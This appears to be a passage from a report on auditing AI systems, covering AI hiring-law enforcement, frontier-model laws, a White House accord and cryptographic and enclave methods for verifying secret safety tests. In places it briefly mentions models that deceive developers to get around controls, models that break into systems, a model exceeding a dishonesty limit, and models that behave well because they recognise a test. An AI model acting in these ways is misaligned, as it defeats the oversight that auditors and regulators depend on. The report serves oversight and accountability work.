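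Dye's model of disclosure has the same problem, because buyers can't tell a seller with a bad result from one that never ran a test. Suppose half of all employers use a tool that the law covers, and a fifth of those publish an audit. A job seeker who finds no audit on an employer's website should lower their estimate of the chance that the employer uses a covered tool from 50% to about 44%. If every covered employer obeyed the law, the estimate should fall to zero. A job seeker who wrongly assumes that everyone obeys will conclude from the missing audit that no software is screening applicants, and may be worse off than someone who has never heard of the law.

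The city could fix much of this without requiring any more audits. It could make every large employer state whether it uses software to score applicants and, if so, why it thinks the law does or does not apply. Employers would then have to lie to hide a covered tool. The city could also create a public register of the audits, which it does not have now, so that nobody would need to search 391 websites to find them.

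### How well the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

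Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, but the comparison suggests that a regulator that reads an audit quickly may miss most of what a more thorough reader would question.

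The 32 companies were also unusual because DCWP took their names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. DCWP therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and did not do the same for the majority, which had published no audits.

The city relied on complaints to catch the others. When the comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two genuine complaints in two years. So few complaints would be weak evidence of compliance even if the helpline worked perfectly, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

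DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though the way it had looked was unlikely to find any. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to send complaints to the right place, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to search for violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. It also declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate fully the problems the comptroller had found.

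The extent of DCWP's enforcement powers is unclear. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells audits under this law, report that the law allows the department to act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say it gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. Both accounts may be partly right, since DCWP can read employers' websites at any time but may be unable to make an employer that has disclosed nothing reveal which software it uses.

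Stricter enforcement could also make some findings even less visible. DLA Piper, a law firm that sells such advice, suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing audits with outside lawyers. The review would help them correct mistakes before the city found them, but legal privilege generally keeps it confidential.

### Who is covered by the laws on frontier models

New laws in Europe and three American states apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The laws use numerical thresholds to define their scope, which should leave less room for null compliance. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

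Under such a rule, OpenAI could not exempt a model simply by declaring that the model is not a frontier model, as it did with GPT-4.1. But developers often keep secret how much computing went into a model, so outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a missing report is a violation. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring developers to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the Act's threshold. New York has opened a register for large developers ahead of its own law, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the state publishes the names, anyone could check whether each company has published what the law requires.

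| | Starting date | What the public gets | What the regulator also gets | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full report on each model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of the risks from internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days | None required |
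| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious incidents | Annual audits from 2028 |

### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

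A developer that follows the code gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact the report only if national security laws require it. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it first submits an interim report.

The public gets much less information than the regulator. The developer publishes a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code therefore treats the regulator as the main relying party. A bank may learn nothing new about a model, although it can reasonably take some comfort from knowing that the regulator has the full report and can fine the developer.

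The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model before its release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looks for evaluators early and finds none who are qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can do this work. A developer with demanding security conditions might find no suitable evaluator willing to accept them.

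The code uses words such as "adequate" and does not set a minimum for every test, so developers and evaluators can dispute how much access these evaluators should get. It is more specific about research after a model's release, when outside evaluators should get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. Before release, a developer could argue that a week of queries to the finished model is enough and that anything more would endanger its secrets. An evaluator like Apollo Research, which wants to examine training as well as the finished model, would call that far too little. Two parties can disagree widely even after signing an agreement, as Apollo and OpenAI did over their embedded assessment.

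A precise rule would also have drawbacks, because a fixed list of required access would soon be out of date, and a test of chemistry knowledge needs much less access than a search for hidden goals. But while "adequate" remains undefined, the developer initially decides what it means, and an evaluator that wants more access has to persuade the developer or complain to the AI Office.

The AI Office can check a developer's report by demanding documents, evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. These powers are only four months old, and models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

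### The American state laws

California's law requires developers to tell the public more than the European code does. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If this law had applied to xAI in August 2025, the company might have faced legal trouble for releasing a coding model that exceeded the dishonesty limit in its own policy.

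Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. They still partly fill a gap in the European code, which requires the full report only once a model goes on the market.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The break-ins by Anthropic's models hurt nobody, so developers might not have to report similar incidents under that criterion. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows a significantly higher risk of catastrophe.

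The law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements should make redactions easier to judge, but METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that only someone who has read the redacted passage can tell whether the stated reason is right.

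California does not require an independent audit of the developer's account. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law instead forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $300 million.

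Compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a developer words its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A developer that writes its own rules can leave itself room to interpret them, much as employers in New York City can decide whether the hiring law covers them.

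New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and nearly the same redaction rules, but it gives developers less time to report serious incidents. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not take effect until January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Developers will have the same power over their auditors that the factories in Gujarat had if they choose and pay them. Under Local Law 144, officials found one problem where better-prepared reviewers found 17, which suggests that Illinois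 will also need people who can tell a good audit from a poor one.

### The White House accord

The American federal government has asked for audits without requiring them by law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are the companies involved. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

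- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer covers hacking and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models do not break into other systems. Because the controls apply during training, an audit of them could cover models that the company never releases, which is an advantage over a system card.

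The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

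The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, according to the White House, each company agreed to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor by the end of December. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

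A company must hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, since Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By the end of January, a company could have met every deadline before an auditor has tested any controls. The early deadlines do at least give outsiders a date when they can ask each company whom it has hired.

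The accord sets no common standard for the audit. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but until they do, each can decide for itself what good controls look like. The auditor assesses those controls, so the audit, like a SOC 2 report, need not include a test of how dangerous a model is.

The accord also does not define independence. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that it does not settle who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could judge controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its scope. Two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and recommends accreditation as one remedy, so stricter rules could bring the firm business. The objection is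 still sound. Even New York City's hiring law bars auditors who helped to develop a tool from auditing it.

One company could meet the accord's requirement by paying a large consulting firm, and another by relying on a non-profit that takes no payment and already has staff in the company's offices. Both could count as external auditors or evaluators, but a buyer should trust their reports to different degrees.

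For a buyer, the accord's most important omission is that it does not require the company to show the auditor's report to customers, regulators or the public. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the board would know what the auditor had examined and found, but the company could announce that it had passed an independent audit and release nothing else. A bank choosing between two such vendors would know only that both had an auditor.

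A company that misrepresented such an audit could still face legal action. The FTC treated Evolv's misleading account of an "independent" test as deceptive, although no law had required the test. Andrew Ferguson, who set out the charges in that case, is now a vice chair of the AI task force. But someone would first have to discover the misrepresentation, as IPVM did with Evolv by obtaining emails and drafts.

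## Proposals for verifying results that stay secret

Under the White House accord, a three-week test of one model and years of unrestricted access could both count as an independent audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell such audits apart. Other researchers are building cryptographic and hardware tools that let a vendor prove certain facts about a test while keeping the test, the model or both secret.

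### The four AI Assurance Levels

At each level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs are the researchers' own loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | Standard tests found no glaring problem in that system | $300,000–$600,000 |
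| 2 (moderate) | Key systems without their safeguards, samples of test logs, unredacted safety arguments, incident records and staff from several departments, for months | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | In the areas examined, the company ran its tests as described and did not report only the good ones | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Any system, record or decision, including the inner workings of models, for years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company made no secret training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
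| 4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to the rules even if it tried hard to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 "the peak of current practices". They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but think level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments begin soon.

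The first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of level 2, but METR still relied on the company's good faith for facts it could not check. Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, and a third party would settle disputes. That would restore some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman described.

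An audit's level describes how sure the auditor is of the findings. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a vendor that advertises a "level 2 audit" without disclosing what the auditor found has told buyers nothing about how safe the company is.

### How many results an auditor has to re-run

At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and the sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a company has recorded 2,000 results and 5% of them are false. A result chosen at random has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that 60 such results are all true is

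0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result. This chance would be almost the same for 20,000 results, because it depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the total.

The calculation assumes that:

- the auditor picks the 60 at random, after the company has handed over a final list
- the list includes every result the company obtained
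- the company has kept the exact model version, prompts and settings
- a re-run always exposes a false result and never casts doubt on a true one.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because language models give different answers between runs. If a re-run exposes a false result only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 119 re-runs to get back to 95%. If each true result has a 2% chance of looking false when re-run, even an honest company has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 re-runs. The auditor and the company need to agree beforehand how large a difference between runs counts as a discrepancy.

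Random checks are also unlikely to catch a single falsified result. A company whose model is near a safety threshold might need to falsify only the one result that would delay a release, and a random sample of 60 results out of 2,000 has a 3% chance of including it. An auditor should therefore re-run every test whose result is close to a threshold and use random checks for the rest.

### Fixing the test and its results in advance

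Spot checks fail if the company can rewrite its records once it knows which ones the auditor wants. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives its two essential properties: the commitment reveals nothing about the information, and nobody can later open it to show something different. A vendor could use one as follows:

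1. Before the test, the vendor writes a file containing the questions, the scoring rules, the model version and the planned number of runs.
2. It adds a long random number and puts the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file would change the fingerprint completely.
3. It publishes the fingerprint, which fixes the date, and keeps the file secret.
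4. After the test, it does the same with the results.
5. When an auditor or regulator asks, the vendor hands over the files and the random numbers. The auditor recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the published ones.

The random number prevents people from guessing the score. If the file held only a score from 0 to 100, anyone could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

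A vendor can also reveal only some of the results it has committed to. It fingerprints each of its 2,000 results separately, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until only one is left, which it publishes. To reveal one result, it shows that result and 11 other fingerprints, which together are enough to recalculate the published one. An auditor can then check 60 results without seeing the other 1,940.

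Commitments take little effort to make, and they would have been useful in some of the cases described above. For example, if the British AISI published a fingerprint of the plan it writes before each test, it could reveal the plan years later, when the details were no longer sensitive, and prove that it was written before the test.

The method has two gaps. A vendor can commit to a false number, so somebody still has to re-run the tests. It can also publish fingerprints of 20 result files and reveal only the best. A public register that accepted one plan per model and test would make that harder. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar system for benchmark scores, with the commitments on a blockchain so that no single organisation controls the record. It also argues for keeping AI judges blind, because some judges in its pilot study changed their scores when they were not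 blind.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. In an AI evaluation, the secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a vendor could use such proofs to back up a published score:

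1. The vendor converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy. This step also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the normal way and saves the answers.
3. For each answer, it generates a proof that a model with a particular fingerprint produced that answer from that question.
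4. It publishes the proofs with the answers, or combines them into a single proof of the overall score and keeps the answers private.

Anyone with the checking key can then verify the score, usually within seconds. Making the proofs is much harder. The largest language model South and colleagues tried was a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters, and a single proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Each token, the word or piece of a word the model produces at each step, needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of computing, although many machines could share the work.

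The methods have improved greatly since then. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes less than 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens of text. That model is about 50,000 times as large as the nanoGPT. At this speed, a test of 1,000 questions of that length, each with a one-token answer, would take about nine days on a single graphics processor, and longer answers would take more time.

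The start-up Attestable reports a much faster system, which proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, it could prove 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each in under three hours. But *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August review of such figures by the technology company noze, points out that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the measurement. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how hard its proofs would be to fake. A buyer would have to take the reported speed on trust, as with the undisclosed evaluations the system is meant to check.

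Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for quick, approximate calculations with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need exact calculations with numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the model. To make this manageable, developers usually round the model's numbers, so the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use.

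Some researchers save time by checking only part of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only a sample of them. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. Because only a sample is checked, this method can miss a small alteration, just as 60 re-runs can miss a single false result.

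*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs, because the auditor chooses the inputs. The vendor commits to a model's weights once, at release, and can reuse that commitment in later audits. Xia and colleagues report that proving the covered operations for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, a total they reached by timing the operations separately and adding up the times. The system proves a score on a training objective, so it would need further work before it could prove the result of a safety test.

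Safety test results are harder to prove than multiple-choice results because the score often depends on more than the model's output. If the test asks a model to write a program, someone has to run the program to score the answer. If another AI model grades the answers, the vendor has to prove the grader's calculations too. A test of an agent also involves websites and other software that the proof doesn't cover.

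### Running a secret test on a secret model

Secure hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its users have to trust the company that made it. An enclave is a sealed section of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave. Outsiders can check the signature to learn which software that is.

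Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves for safety tests. The vendor and auditor first check the signed fingerprint to make sure the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The auditor then uploads an encrypted test, and the vendor uploads an encrypted model. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so the questions stay hidden from the vendor and the weights from the auditor. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It also signs a statement that links this result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and publishes the statement in a public log.

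The team tried this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three common benchmarks:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, but the bigger expense came from using ordinary processors, which were about 100 times slower than a graphics processor. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of using a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that matches their figures without the enclave. They expected secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

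The enclave also had so little memory that the team had to compress the model. On a general knowledge test, the compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The enclave can certify that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two are equally safe.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first such test to combine one organisation's secret commercial model with another's secret benchmark. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a secure graphics processor. The questions, which covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve that no model had processed before. Staff at AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, decrypted and judged the answers. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI, the same technology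 had handled only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data.

The November paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from a measurement in the pilot. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews now take more effort than the computing.

The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google in several ways. In the full design, each side can hide parts of its code only if those parts use approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Google's software to meet this condition would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google also supplied the cloud computer and the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. If a buyer suspects the vendor of cheating, someone other than the vendor should run the computer.

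Even then, the buyer has to trust the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves, and noze notes that Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters most when the vendor keeps the machine in its own building. Running the same test on several manufacturers' chips would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make leaks more likely, because an attacker could steal the model or the questions by breaking into any one of the chips.

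Size is another obstacle. The Gemini pilot used one graphics processor, while the largest models need many working together. The paper was meant to show that the method works and reports no safety scores for Gemini, an omission that illustrates how a company can have a result verified without publishing it.

### Whether customers get the model that passed

A proof or signed statement about a test identifies the tested model by its fingerprint, but it doesn't show that the same model later answers customers' questions. A vendor might switch to a cheaper model, or a company that resells access might do so without the vendor's knowledge.

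South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge an answer after they receive it. The vendor then has to prove that a model with the published fingerprint produced that answer. Since the vendor doesn't know in advance which answers customers will challenge, it can't use the right model only for those. By the same arithmetic as before, if a vendor uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 60 random challenges have about a 95% chance of exposing it. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the customer's question goes to an enclave, which checks the model's fingerprint and signs each answer along with the audit result.

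Customers of the leading companies cannot yet do either. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's service for running Gemini does not give customers signed evidence from secure hardware, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such option. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. This work suggests that Anthropic considers the problem worth solving, but customers will benefit only when they can ask for the proofs.

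A fingerprint of the weights also covers only part of a product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a changed instruction, a looser filter or a new tool can alter the risk while the model stays the same. If Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, their fingerprints match even though their safeguards differ. A bank could then receive a valid proof about a jailbreak test that was run on the wrong product. The commitment would have to include the safeguards and settings.

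### Poor tests and missing results

Even a flawless proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues put it. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed Epic's accuracy figures for its first sepsis model and given hospitals even more confidence in it, although the model often reacted to what doctors already suspected. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would also get a valid proof of its good score.

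These tools do not stop selective reporting either. A vendor can run a test 20 times, generate a proof for the best run and delete the rest. Requiring the vendor to use an enclave that logs every run would not be enough, because it could run the test on other machines first and use the enclave only when it expected to pass.

A better defence is to let an outsider choose the questions and keep them secret. Google could not have rehearsed the exact questions in the AVERI test, because no model had been given them before. But Google could have run similar tests of its own, and outsiders could learn nothing about those tests from a good result on AVERI's questions.

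To find tests that a company has hidden, an auditor would need a complete account of how the company uses its computers. Brundage and colleagues expect level 3 to reveal major secret training runs, but only level 4 to reveal smaller jobs. A safety test can be a very small job. Until such accounts exist, auditors are more likely to learn of a missing result from test logs and the employees who ran the test.
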